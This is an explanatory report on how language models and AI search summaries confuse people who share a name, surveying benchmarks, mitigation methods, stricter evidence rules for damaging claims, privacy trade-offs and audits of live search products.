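Here m is the number of people, y is the model's answer, and R is the share of the words in a name or fact that also appear in y. R counts only words that the namesakes don't share, so it includes "Felix" but not "Grundy". Llama 2 7B's merged answer contains all the dates but neither first name, so it scores 0. Mistral's answer scores 0.5 and GPT-4's scores 1.

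The formula checks only that the words are present. An answer that swapped Felix's and Joseph's dates would also score 1. Lee and colleagues found no such swaps in the 600 answers they inspected. Other researchers have developed a measure, D-FActScore, that accounts for facts attached to the wrong namesake.

The table gives each model's entity-answer recall on the test questions. GPT-4 answered only 500 of the 7,220 because of its cost.

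| Passages supplied | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct passage | 0.816 | 0.841 | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Only correct passages, up to five | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.372 | 0.244 | 0.234 |
| Correct passages plus distracting ones | 0.358 | 0.392 | 0.356 | 0.219 | 0.198 |
| Only correct passages, after two worked examples | 0.647 | 0.504 | 0.291 | 0.288 | 0.273 |

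The scores for single passages are slightly inflated because the researchers accepted the shared name alone when there was no one else to confuse the person with. (Their text gives the range as 0.70 to 0.80, but their table shows 0.76 to 0.84.) In a fairer comparison that counts only the facts and not the names, GPT-4 reproduced 85.5% of the words in the correct answers when given the passages one at a time, but 63.2% when given them together.

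The worked examples showed the models an answer that named each entity, such as one explaining that the passages describe two different Griswold Houses. With these examples, GPT-4 gave complete answers 59% of the time, up from 39%, and merged entities 13% of the time, down from 21%. Without them, every model merged entities in 19% to 23% of its answers, so GPT-4 was no better than much weaker models at avoiding this error.

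Few of these errors look invented. On average, at least 84% of the words in each model's answers appeared in the supplied passages; for GPT-4, about 90% or more did. Word overlap can't prove that a passage supports every claim, but it is consistent with Bing's summary of the two men named Battle.

### Newer tests and what they count

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) tested slightly newer ones with WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions about details that each namesake has, such as an occupation or a date of birth. One example pairs a question about George Washington's occupation with passages about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist.

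The models received the passages one at a time, then all together, and then all together with worked examples and a warning that the passages conflicted. The table shows the accuracy of four models.

| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, with warning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1% | 53.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
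| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |

Llama 3 did much better than the others because it usually tried to list every answer, whether or not it had received a warning. But the scoring rule only requires all the answers to be present, so a high score doesn't show that a model kept different people apart. For example, a response stating that George Washington was a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist would pass even if it described all three as one man.

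A model can also score low because it declines to answer. For each model, Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses that contained none of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 99% of them, often with a request to clarify which of several people with the name the user meant. Qwen had declined in only 8% and often chose one person without mentioning the others, which is more likely to mislead a reader.

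*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) made the problem more like a web search. Its dataset, RAMDocs, takes 500 questions from AmbigDocs and varies the number of passages that support each correct answer. It also adds up to two passages with a false answer and up to two that are irrelevant or low-quality. A model passes only if it gives all the correct answers and no false ones.

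The researchers also proposed a method called MADAM-RAG, which works as follows:

- Each passage goes to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that passage alone.
- Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
- The agents read this and may revise their own answers, for up to three rounds. The process stops early if nobody changes anything.

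In one example, three agents report different birth years for Michael Jordan: 1963, 1956 and 1998. The aggregator can keep the first two, because 1963 is the basketball player's birth year and 1956 is a professor's, and drop 1998, which is false.

| Model | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
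| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Separate reading probably helps because an agent given one passage usually has only one person to write about. The aggregator can still mix people up, and the gains shrink when some passages are false. With five passages and three rounds, the method can also take 18 calls to the model instead of one, which would be a lot for a free search summary.

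*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a more recent model, GPT-5, with a search tool on 3,600 questions that needed several steps, half of them containing an ambiguous name. Its recall was 0.71 on the ordinary questions and 0.48 on the ambiguous ones, while its precision barely differed (0.93 and 0.91). Most of what it returned was correct, but it often missed one of the possible meanings.

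The researchers found missing evidence in 71% of GPT-5's failures and faulty reasoning over retrieved documents in 12%. Asking the model to list the possible meanings before searching raised its recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13. Many of the names are film titles such as *Heat*, so the results may not carry over to private individuals, about whom a search engine can find much less.

Current models also have trouble sorting publications by author. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) compares several models on the records of 50 researchers, which contain about 5,000 papers in total. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower.

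The newer models in these tests seem better at recognizing that several people share a name. But none of the newer tests measures merged answers as Lee and colleagues did, so they can't show whether the frontier models of 2026 have a lower rate than GPT-4's 21%.

### When only the namesake's page turns up

People who search for a name often want one particular person, not a list of everyone who has it. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 192 multiple-choice questions based on AmbigDocs. One question asks for the 2010 population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, which was 2,091. The misleading passage correctly gives the population of another Adams Township, in Coshocton County, as 790.

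The researchers tested six open models on questions that each had answered correctly without a passage. Given only the passage about the namesake, the models switched to the answer in that passage 73.6% of the time on average. When the researchers added a passage about the right entity, the rate fell to 4.9%. There were only 42 to 73 such questions per model, and none of the models was a frontier model, but the difference is very large.

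The lower figure may not reassure someone with a clean record. If a user asks about a musician's criminal convictions and he has none, there will usually be no page that states this, and the only passages that answer the question will be about other people. The search engine may retrieve many pages about the musician's career, but they would not directly contradict the namesake's answer, as the correct passage did in this experiment. This is an inference from the design of the test, since the researchers did not ask about criminal records.

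Wang, Chu and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a misleading passage applied to the question. This part of the study included passages about the wrong date or place as well as the wrong entity. The models identified the mismatch 62.4% of the time, but in 20.3% of those cases they still chose the passage's answer when answering the question itself. The experiment on sources' track records showed a similar gap between identifying a clue and using it.

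Telling the models to use only applicable evidence roughly halved these errors across the whole dataset, from 29.3% to 15.1%, mostly because the models abstained 78% of the time. The instruction also lowered their accuracy from 98.8% to 93.8% when the correct passage was present, which would be a small drawback when the question involves a criminal allegation.

### The pull of the better-known namesake

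A model may also favour one namesake because that person is better known. Researchers who study entity linking, the task of matching a name to an entry in a catalogue, call this *entity overshadowing*, a term Provatorova and colleagues used in 2021. It occurs when a system chooses a famous entity even though the context points to an obscure one with the same name. Pham and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about George Washington with facts about the president and ignores the passages about the inventor and the trombonist.

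In the same year, Chen and colleagues introduced AmbER sets, which are groups of Wikipedia entities that share a name, to study ambiguous names and the role of popularity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of Billy Preston, the name of both a basketball player and a musician. With these sets, researchers can ask a system similar questions about a famous person and an obscure one who share a name, and see whether it does worse on one of them.

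Popularity can affect an answer through the retrieved passages, most of which will usually be about the famous person, or through the model's training. Wang, Prasad and colleagues tested the effect of the number of passages alone by giving Llama 3.3 70B one passage supporting one correct answer and one to three supporting another. As the imbalance grew, performance with the ordinary prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG reduced this effect, since the number of passages supporting other answers can't influence an agent while it reads its own passage.

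The effect of training is harder to isolate. Lee and colleagues suggest that it might explain why Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B, because a model with more knowledge of the world may favour particular people or answers, but they did not test this. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports more recent results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. All three reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the famous people they resembled. Gemini and GPT also identified 14% to 20% of made-up names as belonging to specific people.

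One hypothesis is that overshadowing caused another man's convictions to be attributed to Ashley MacIsaac. A model that reads "MacIsaac" in a court report from Atlantic Canada may connect the report to the fiddler, because he is the MacIsaac most common in its training data. Even a different first name might not prevent this if the model gave it too little weight. The search engine could also have caused the error by retrieving a report about the other man for a question about the fiddler.

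MacIsaac's fame could also have helped prevent the error, because a model trained on many texts about him, none mentioning a major conviction, should be less likely to attribute one to him. One way to test the hypothesis would be to replace the musician's name with an unknown person's, keep the court report and biography otherwise the same, and see whether the model merges the two men less often.

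The Battle case partly fits the idea, since Bing's summary spelled the professor's first name like that of the convicted man, who had a Wikipedia page. But "Jeffrey" is the more common spelling, so the model may simply have defaulted to it.

### Why a model that can tell people apart may still merge them

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal representations of five models to test whether they distinguish entities with the same name. When a model processes a word, each layer produces a vector that represents the word in its context. If the model distinguishes between people named "Obama", the vectors for Barack Obama should form one group and those for Michelle Obama another.

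The researchers measured this on about 160,000 sentences. They combined purity and inverse purity, the measures used in the first Web People Search contest, into an F1 score. They then plotted the score against the ambiguity of the names and took the area under the curve (AUC) as an average over easy and difficult names. For ambiguous names, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 would be perfect separation.

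In Llama 2 7B, context separated the vectors for Georgia the country from those for Georgia the US state. The vectors were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separate by layer 8, as the score rose from 0.38 to 0.87.

Sakata and colleagues copied the vectors for individual mentions into a new prompt that asked Llama 2 13B which of two entities the mention referred to. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18. Moving a vector into another prompt may lose some information, so the model might do better with the original text.

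Answers may still merge people for several reasons. The separation was clearest in the early layers and weaker in the later ones, which are closer to the model's choice of words. The researchers also simplified the vectors with a method that uses the correct labels to find the most useful differences. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when writing. Even if the model distinguishes two women named Dora Tanswick as it reads, it has to keep them separate across several passages and in its answer, where a sentence that begins with "she" can leave it unclear which woman is meant.

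The worked examples in AmbigDocs support this explanation. They contained no information about the people in the test questions, yet with them GPT-4's share of complete answers rose by 20 percentage points. In many of those cases, GPT-4 must already have been able to use the passages to tell the entities apart, and needed only an example of an answer that did so.

Prompts can't help if the passages lack the necessary details. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) describes a test in which five language models judged whether records from the Mongol world concerned the same historical person. Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, and every model got all five wrong when it saw only the names. When the models also had evidence from the sources, such as dates, relatives and political setting, they resolved all of these cases except for one abstention. A model given a court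 report cut down to a surname and a sentence would be much closer to judging from the name alone.

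## Ways to keep people with the same name apart

The most direct way to prevent conflation is to sort the retrieved pages by person before the model writes the answer. This takes four steps:

- Check whether more than one person may have the name.
- Group the pages so that each group is about one person.
- Choose the group about the person the user means.
- Write the answer from that group alone.

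*mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that compiles a well-known expert's published work into instructions for AI agents. The instructions would be useless if they combined two people with the same name, such as an economist and a basketball coach. Before collecting anything, the tool runs one web search and has a language model decide whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks a person, or the tool stops if no user is present. A search engine could probably run a check this small, but a single search may find only the most famous person with the name.

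For the second step, *RATE* (2026), which is about finding expert reviewers for scientific papers, prompts a language model to group author records by main institution and to keep any record without an institution separate. Keeping those records separate is cautious, but grouping by institution would split up the papers of a researcher who changed universities and combine those of two namesakes at the same university.

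Some indirect evidence supports the last step. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), frontier models answered 2,925 questions, each involving two scientists. When the prompt contained only the scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When it contained a profile of each scientist, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors. The two scientists had different names, so the questions didn't test conflation, but the results fit the earlier finding that models do better when they read each passage separately.

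Suppose someone types only "Dora Tanswick", hoping to read about the Eastmere dentist. Each step could go wrong:

| Step | What goes wrong | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Check the name | Neither woman is in the search engine's database of people, so the system assumes there is only one | A dentist pleaded guilty to fraud |
| Group the pages | The court report names the defrauded insurer, Eastmere Mutual, and the system takes Eastmere for the defendant's home town | A dentist pleaded guilty to fraud |
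| Choose the group | The fraud has three newspaper reports and the dentist has one page, so the system picks the larger group | A correct account of the wrong woman |
| Write the answer | The user asks whether patients have complained, and a new search for the name brings back the court report | A correct biography with the fraud added |

Choosing the wrong group may be the hardest mistake to notice, because every sentence is true of the woman it describes. The chance of a mistake also grows with each step. If each of the four steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 81% of the time.

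### Linking names to a catalogue

Entity linking, which matches names to entries in a catalogue such as Wikidata, can help group pages by person, because two pages linked to different entries should be about different people.

Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models*, describe a system that first finds the names in a text and then decides which entry each one refers to. Before the second stage, they have a language model fill out partial names. In "Angelina met her partner Brad and her father Jon in AK", the model expands "Angelina" to "Angelina Jolie" and "AK" to "Alaska". This could help with court reports that give only a surname after the first paragraph. It could also cause harm if a model expanded "MacIsaac" to "Ashley MacIsaac" and so removed the only sign that his identity was uncertain.

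*Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a language model could choose the entry for a name without any training for the task. A search program finds up to 16 candidates. The model then receives the text, the marked name and a description of each candidate, and answers with a candidate's number or "None of the candidates".

The best earlier system in the comparison had an average F1 score of 82.3 across nine test sets. GPT-5.4 mini reached 86.3 with a simple keyword search and 88.5 with a trained search program. The gain was larger, from 66.3 to 83.8, on a test set in which a famous entity overshadows the right one. Overshadowing still caused errors. In several texts about football matches, the model chose the country England even though the England team was among the candidates.

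Step-by-step reasoning can help too, but it takes a lot of computation. In November, *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compared two ways for small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, to choose an entry. One method scored each candidate separately, while the other reasoned about a shortlist ten times and took the most common answer.

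On test sets based on Wikipedia, which the models had trained on, reasoning corrected 2.9% of the choices and made 3.0% wrong. On fictional worlds that were new to the models, such as Star Trek, it corrected 9.2% and made 3.2% wrong, which raised accuracy from 77.6% to 83.7%. The gain was largest, at 8.7 points, in the cases closest to namesakes, where the name matched an entry's title except for a phrase added to distinguish that entry from others.

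The accuracy figures for fictional worlds exclude the 32% of names for which the search had not found the right entry. Counting those as errors would lower the 83.7% to roughly 57%. Better reasoning wouldn't fix these errors, because the right entry is not among the candidates.

A system can also save its links and reuse them. In *Follow the Entities* (September 2026), Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues built a map of a document collection for search agents, AI systems that run several searches and read the results. Each person, project or product mentioned in at least two documents gets a page that lists facts with their sources and links to the documents.

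With this map, the quality of answers and retrieval rose by 6.4 to 11.7 points on average, and the agents read 34% to 57% less text. A map of 2,819 documents cost up to $4,732 to build with GPT-5.5 but no more than $75 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and Luna's map still improved the results of all four models that used it. These scores don't measure how often a page mixes information about two people. Such a mistake could affect every later answer that relied on the page.

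### People who have no entry

Most private individuals have no entry in Wikidata, so a system that has to choose an entry for one will choose a namesake's. The usual score for entity linking misses these errors because, as Polat and colleagues explain, it counts only names whose correct entry exists. A system could link every unknown Dora Tanswick to a famous one without lowering its score.

Polat and colleagues tested a related case, in which the right entry exists but the search has missed it. Their best setup, GPT-5.4 mini with keyword search, answered "None of the candidates" in only 45% of these cases, and 75% of its "none" answers were right. A small model with brief training correctly gave this answer in 56% of these cases, but only 56% of its "none" answers were right. Recognising that someone has no entry at all may be even harder if the candidates include a person with exactly the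 same name.

Another solution is to create entries as new people appear. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, August 2026) describes a system that does this. GPT-5.1 listed facts from memory, and the system compared each new name with the entries already in the catalogue. A smaller model could match the name to one of five candidates, or answer "None of the above" or "Unsure". After "None of the above", the system wrote a short description of the entity and compared it with entries that had exactly the same name. If none matched, it created a new entry.

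The finished catalogue has about 1.6 million entries, and 131,990 of them share 41,275 names. It keeps apart 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law". Hu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 98 of 100 same-name merges were right, as were all 100 pairs kept separate. Without the second comparison, the system wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities with existing ones.

In a sample of 1,000 entries, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, so a catalogue of this kind can extend well beyond famous people. But all its entries came from one model's memory, which probably doesn't include someone like a small-town dentist.

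None of these four studies from August to November 2026 tested people separately from places, organisations and other entities. None used a live search of the whole web, though one version of Polat and colleagues' system queried Wikipedia's own search. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) involves real people and checks their employers, locations and roles against live web pages, but it measures whether the people found fit a request, not whether an answer has confused two of them.

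A system may have to group pages about private individuals without a catalogue of people to match them to. Researchers have long grouped scientific papers by author this way, but one of the tests in *GRAND-HC* (2026) gives the system the true number of authors who share the name, which a search engine doesn't have for women called Dora Tanswick.

Some pages will contain too little information to place them in any group. Jeong and colleagues' system can link a mention to an existing entity, add a new one, or leave the mention unresolved, which creates no link. A search system could likewise leave such a page out of its summary and still show it in the ordinary results. The summary would be shorter, but it would not attribute the page to the wrong person.

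### Listing, asking or abstaining

When the system can't tell which person the user means, it can list the possible people, ask the user or write no summary. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) combine listing and asking, depending on how many people are possible. With two or three, the system gives a short answer for each. With about four to eight, it gives only the names, and with more it asks an open question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) similarly gives every interpretation with its answer only when there are five or fewer.

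A list of people who share the name suits a search page because the user can read the right entry without typing more. For Dora Tanswick, the list might include "a dentist in Eastmere" and "a Port Hallam woman who pleaded guilty to insurance fraud". Both descriptions are correct, but every patient who looks up the dentist would see the fraud beside her name, and some would misread it as hers. Describing the second woman only as "a Port Hallam resident" would avoid this.

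Lists can also be incomplete. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked from retrieved documents, its clarifying questions left out an average of 36% of the correct options. If a third Dora Tanswick is missing from the list, the user may mistake her for one of the other two.

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unless told to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because people share a name, such as "Who is Ben Stone?" When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding retrieved passages lowered that rate further, which is a bad sign for search summaries,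 since they always start from such passages.

Instructions can make a model ask for clarification too often. A study by He and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol rules for when to ask. It identified 93.3% of the ambiguous questions, but only 48.1% of those that looked ambiguous but were clear from the conversation. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 96.6% for a model with about 3 billion parameters trained on similar examples. A search company could use a small, cheap model to decide when to ask, although this test didn't focus on people's names.

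Whether a question is worth asking depends on the effort it saves. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a whole conversation:

reward = success − cost of the model's words − penalties

regret = reward of a reference strategy − reward of the model

Success is 1 if the model identifies what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. The penalties cover unhelpful or repeated questions, among other things. A model with high regret may have answered too early, asked the wrong question or kept asking after the meaning was clear.

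This score treats all wrong answers alike, whether the model picks the wrong film or attributes a crime to the wrong woman. For names, it would need to penalize damaging mistakes much more heavily. Ta and colleagues also removed "obscure biography traps" and questions whose wording doesn't reveal their ambiguity, so their results provide little evidence about private individuals. For example, "Dora Tanswick dentist" doesn't look ambiguous to anyone who has heard of only one Dora Tanswick.

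A model has difficulty recognizing that a name is ambiguous if it knows of only one person with that name. The method in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) estimates how many interpretations of a question a model knows and uses that number to decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. For example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has different answers for different films, but a model that knows only one of them may not detect the ambiguity. A search system should therefore count the people with the same name in the retrieved pages as well as those the model remembers.

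When a system can't sort the pages by person, the safest choice is to write no summary. This is less of a loss in a search engine than in a chatbot because the user still gets the ordinary results. The user then has to sort the pages, but often knows things the system doesn't, such as the dentist's age or what she looks like.

### A stricter rule for damaging claims

A system could require more evidence before it attributes a crime, a bankruptcy or an illness to someone. For example, it could require a second identifier to match, as well as the name. How much this helps depends on the identifier. The table uses the invented figures from the earlier record-linkage example, and assumes that two records of the same person agree on age 95% of the time and that records of two different people agree on it once in 30.

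| Details that agree | Probability that both pages concern the same person |
|---|---|
| Name | 19% |
| Name and region | 91% |
| Name, region and age | 99.7% |
| Name and date of birth | 99.96% |

If the second identifier were region, about 9 of every 100 people the system linked to a conviction would be innocent. Matching on name and region would therefore miss the earlier 99% threshold, which assumes that a false accusation is 100 times as bad as leaving out a true one. Matching on name and date of birth would meet it. The rule should therefore consider how well each identifier tells people apart, as well as how many identifiers match.

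The main argument for a strict rule is that adding a false conviction to a summary does more harm than leaving out a true one. If a true conviction is left out, the court report can still appear among the ordinary results, but a musician wrongly described as a convict can lose a concert before he knows the summary exists.

Companies may also have a growing legal reason to be careful. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. It also discusses how conflation can produce a false answer from true facts.

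The strongest objection is that a strict rule would hide true information that people need. Suppose the dentist had committed the fraud and then moved to Eastmere. Her patients would have good reason to want to know, but the region would no longer match. Based on the figures above, requiring both region and age to match would reject about one true match in seven, even if every page gave both. Many pages give neither, and a dental practice is unlikely to publish its dentists' ages.

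Caution could also make some people and businesses harder to find. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that liability will lead answer engines to stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. This is a columnist's forecast, not a measured effect, but it is plausible. A small firm that shares its name with another could disappear from summaries. A rule limited to damaging claims would make this less likely, because the summary could still give the firm's address and opening hours.

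Identifiers can also be false, like the allegedly invented football career that Dupré describes. Someone could plant a matching town or employer to borrow a namesake's reputation or to falsely link somebody to a crime. The second identifier should therefore come from a source that neither the person nor an accuser controls.

On balance, a strict rule for damaging claims in summaries seems right, as long as the search engine still shows the original reports. Readers could then find a true conviction, but the company would not have stated in its own words which person was convicted.

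### Correcting a mistake after publication

Google's guidance for site owners covers what to do if its AI features credit their content to someone else. The dentist's problem is different, because the links may correctly credit the newspaper for the fraud report and the dental practice for the biography, in which case neither publisher has anything to correct.

A business can sometimes get a wrong answer changed quickly. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google’s wrong AI Overview answer* describes a software company that, within days, corrected an overview about whether it offers an API, a way for other programs to connect to its product. Semrush sells tools for managing how brands appear in search, so it has an interest in telling success stories. The error was also easier to fix than most mistaken identities, because a company is the natural authority on its own product. A private individual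 who publishes a page saying "I am not the woman convicted of fraud" puts her name and the crime on the same page, which could make the confusion worse.

The correction for Ashley MacIsaac was also quick but incomplete, because the false claim that he had been convicted still appeared when a search included the other man's town. When corrections are made one query at a time, the same error can still appear for searches worded differently.

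A more lasting correction would record that the two men are different people and apply this to every query. The system would also need to check the record whenever it grouped new pages, or it could confuse the two men again after the next news report. This is easier if the system keeps a separate entry for each person than if it gives the model a few passages and stores nothing.

If a search company kept a record of each decision its system made, reviewers could tell whether an error came from the grouping or from the writing. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a website for its catalogue where anyone can see which candidates the system considered for an entry and which facts it used to choose.

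These cases don't show how often complaints succeed. MacIsaac was famous and his story was in the news, while Feature Upvote had a product page and a commercial reason to persist. Someone without these advantages may have much less success.

### The cost in personal data

Most of these remedies work better with more personal information. The details that best separate namesakes, such as dates of birth, addresses, relatives and photographs, are also useful to stalkers and identity thieves. To avoid confusing a dentist with a woman of the same name who committed fraud, a search company might have to compile a profile of the dentist that did not exist before.

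Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their ethics statement. A page that gathers everything about one person may bring together private information scattered across many documents, or reveal documents to people who aren't allowed to see them. The researchers suggest separate maps for different levels of access, along with privacy filters. Separate maps make sense inside a company but don't solve the problem on the public web, where anyone can already read each page and the harm comes from combining them.

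A search engine can limit the privacy risk of telling people apart in several ways. It could group pages by person when a query arrives and then delete the groups, but it would have to repeat the work for every search and couldn't save corrections. It could compare ages or regions instead of exact birth dates and addresses, but more of its matches would be doubtful. It could also use a detail to separate two people without displaying it, although it would still be processing that detail.

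Asking users which person they mean often requires the least new data. Someone looking for a dentist in Eastmere already knows her job and town, and can supply both without the search company keeping a file on her.

Corrections raise the same problem, because a person who reports a mistaken identity may have to prove who she is. The dentist might need to send her date of birth to a search company so that it stops confusing her with a stranger. The company could use that proof only to settle the complaint, then delete it and keep the finding that the two women are different.

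## How to measure both errors in working search products

To find out whether a remedy works, a search company has to count the errors before and after introducing it. The usual scores miss both kinds of error because they measure whether a cited page supports a claim, but not whether the page's author was serious or writing about the right person.

### What a citation check misses

The audit of Google AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues shows how checking claims against their sources can miss both errors. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the cited pages and chose one of five labels: clearly supported, supported in vaguer terms, disputed between sources, contradicted or not mentioned. None of these labels identifies a joke or a page about the wrong person, so the invented wheelbarrow licence would count as clearly supported.

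The researchers' software made the errors harder to catch by removing everything except the main article from each page, including the headers, footers and menus where a site's motto or disclaimer often appears. The checking model still received the page's web address, so it might have recognised The Onion, but its instructions didn't include checking whether a source was serious.

The researchers also had a model rewrite each claim so that it made sense alone, replacing pronouns with full names. "She pleaded guilty to insurance fraud" would become "Dora Tanswick pleaded guilty to insurance fraud". The rewritten claim no longer shows that "she" referred to the dentist.

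One instruction did require the checker to mark claims as incorrect if a summary swapped the figures for two entities. That works when the entities have different names, but it gives the checker no way to tell apart two people called Dora Tanswick.

Xu and colleagues did not collect text from Reddit, Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. The advice to put glue on pizza came from Reddit, so their method would probably have marked it as unsupported. That warning would have been useful, but it would have resulted from the missing Reddit text rather than from recognizing the joke.

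### FActScore

The best-known score of this kind comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It divides an answer into atomic facts, like the atomic claims in the audit, and checks them against a chosen source:

FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the answer

In one study, researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the results against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, the only one with a search engine, 71.5%. The score leaves out biographies that a system declines to write, so a system can raise its score by refusing difficult requests. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the time.

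Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that five were opinions. In one, Perplexity had copied a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman and presented it as fact. This resembles a literal reading of satire, because the words came from a real page but the answer misrepresented the kind of statement they made.

FActScore depends on the source being reliable and consistent. Wikipedia is a reasonable choice for well-known people, and it would not support a joke about wheelbarrows, but it also wouldn't support most true statements about parking permits in Eastmere. If the source is the whole web, the page containing the joke counts as evidence that the joke is true.

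### How D-FActScore penalises merged biographies

FActScore also checks each fact separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama 2 13B. The biography combines the birth year of a swimmer with that name (1936) and the death year of an American football coach with the same name (1970). Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, although no such man existed.

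Their alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps:

- It groups the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about one person.
- It matches each group to the one real person who fits best, and checks the group's facts only against that person's page.

D-FActScore otherwise uses the same formula as FActScore. Consider an invented summary that mixes facts about two women with the same name: "Dora Tanswick is a dentist in Eastmere. She pleaded guilty to insurance fraud." Its FActScore would be 100%. D-FActScore would put both facts in one group, match the group to one of the women and reject the fact about the other, giving 50%.

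Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person. They gave each model the top five passages for a name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automatic version of the method scored the same ones.

| Model | FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (human) | Gap (human) | Gap (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
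| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points | 7.3 points |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points | 2.4 points |

The gap between a model's FActScore and its D-FActScore indicates how much it mixes people up. Llama had a higher FActScore than Tulu because it was good at copying sentences from the passages. Its D-FActScore was lower because it often combined sentences from different people's pages into one life story. Llama's biographies described 1.7 people on average, but a reader would have seen only one. ChatGPT's described 2.3, and a reader would have recognised 2.2.

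The automatic version ranked the models in the same order but detected only about half of Llama's gap and less than half of ChatGPT's. A company that relied on it could seriously underestimate how often its summaries merge people. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current products.

D-FActScore has other limits as a measure for search. It gives every fact equal weight, so a biography with nine correct facts about the dentist and one false conviction would score 90%. It also requires someone to sort the source's pages by person first. Wikipedia has already done this, but Chiang and Lee acknowledge that it is difficult on the open web, for example when it is unclear whether a student's LinkedIn profile and a list of publications belong to the same person. Finally, it doesn't catch misread satire, because a joke about the right person still counts as supported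 if the source includes the page it came from.

### What audits of live products have found

Three large audits have measured the accuracy or sourcing of working products, but none reports a rate for either error.

Xu and colleagues found that about one in nine claims in the overviews they audited was unsupported. These claims were spread across many overviews. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, while 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims. The paper does not discuss satire or namesakes.

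Journalists in the EBU and BBC test asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The rate was 76% for Gemini and 30% to 37% for the others.

Gemini's figure comes mostly from poor sourcing, which was a significant problem in 72% of its answers. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of Gemini's answers were false. The journalists had told the assistants to use reports from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, and the EBU suggests that this may have led Gemini to name broadcasters without linking to them.

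The journalists in this audit did find satire used as fact, because they could recognise their own colleagues' jokes. Such errors are hard to count afterwards because a misread joke can affect several ratings without being recorded as one in any of them. For example, Gemini based an answer about Elon Musk's alleged salute on a comedian's radio segment. The report lists problems with the answer's sourcing, tone and lack of context, as well as an altered quotation and a failure to separate opinion from fact.

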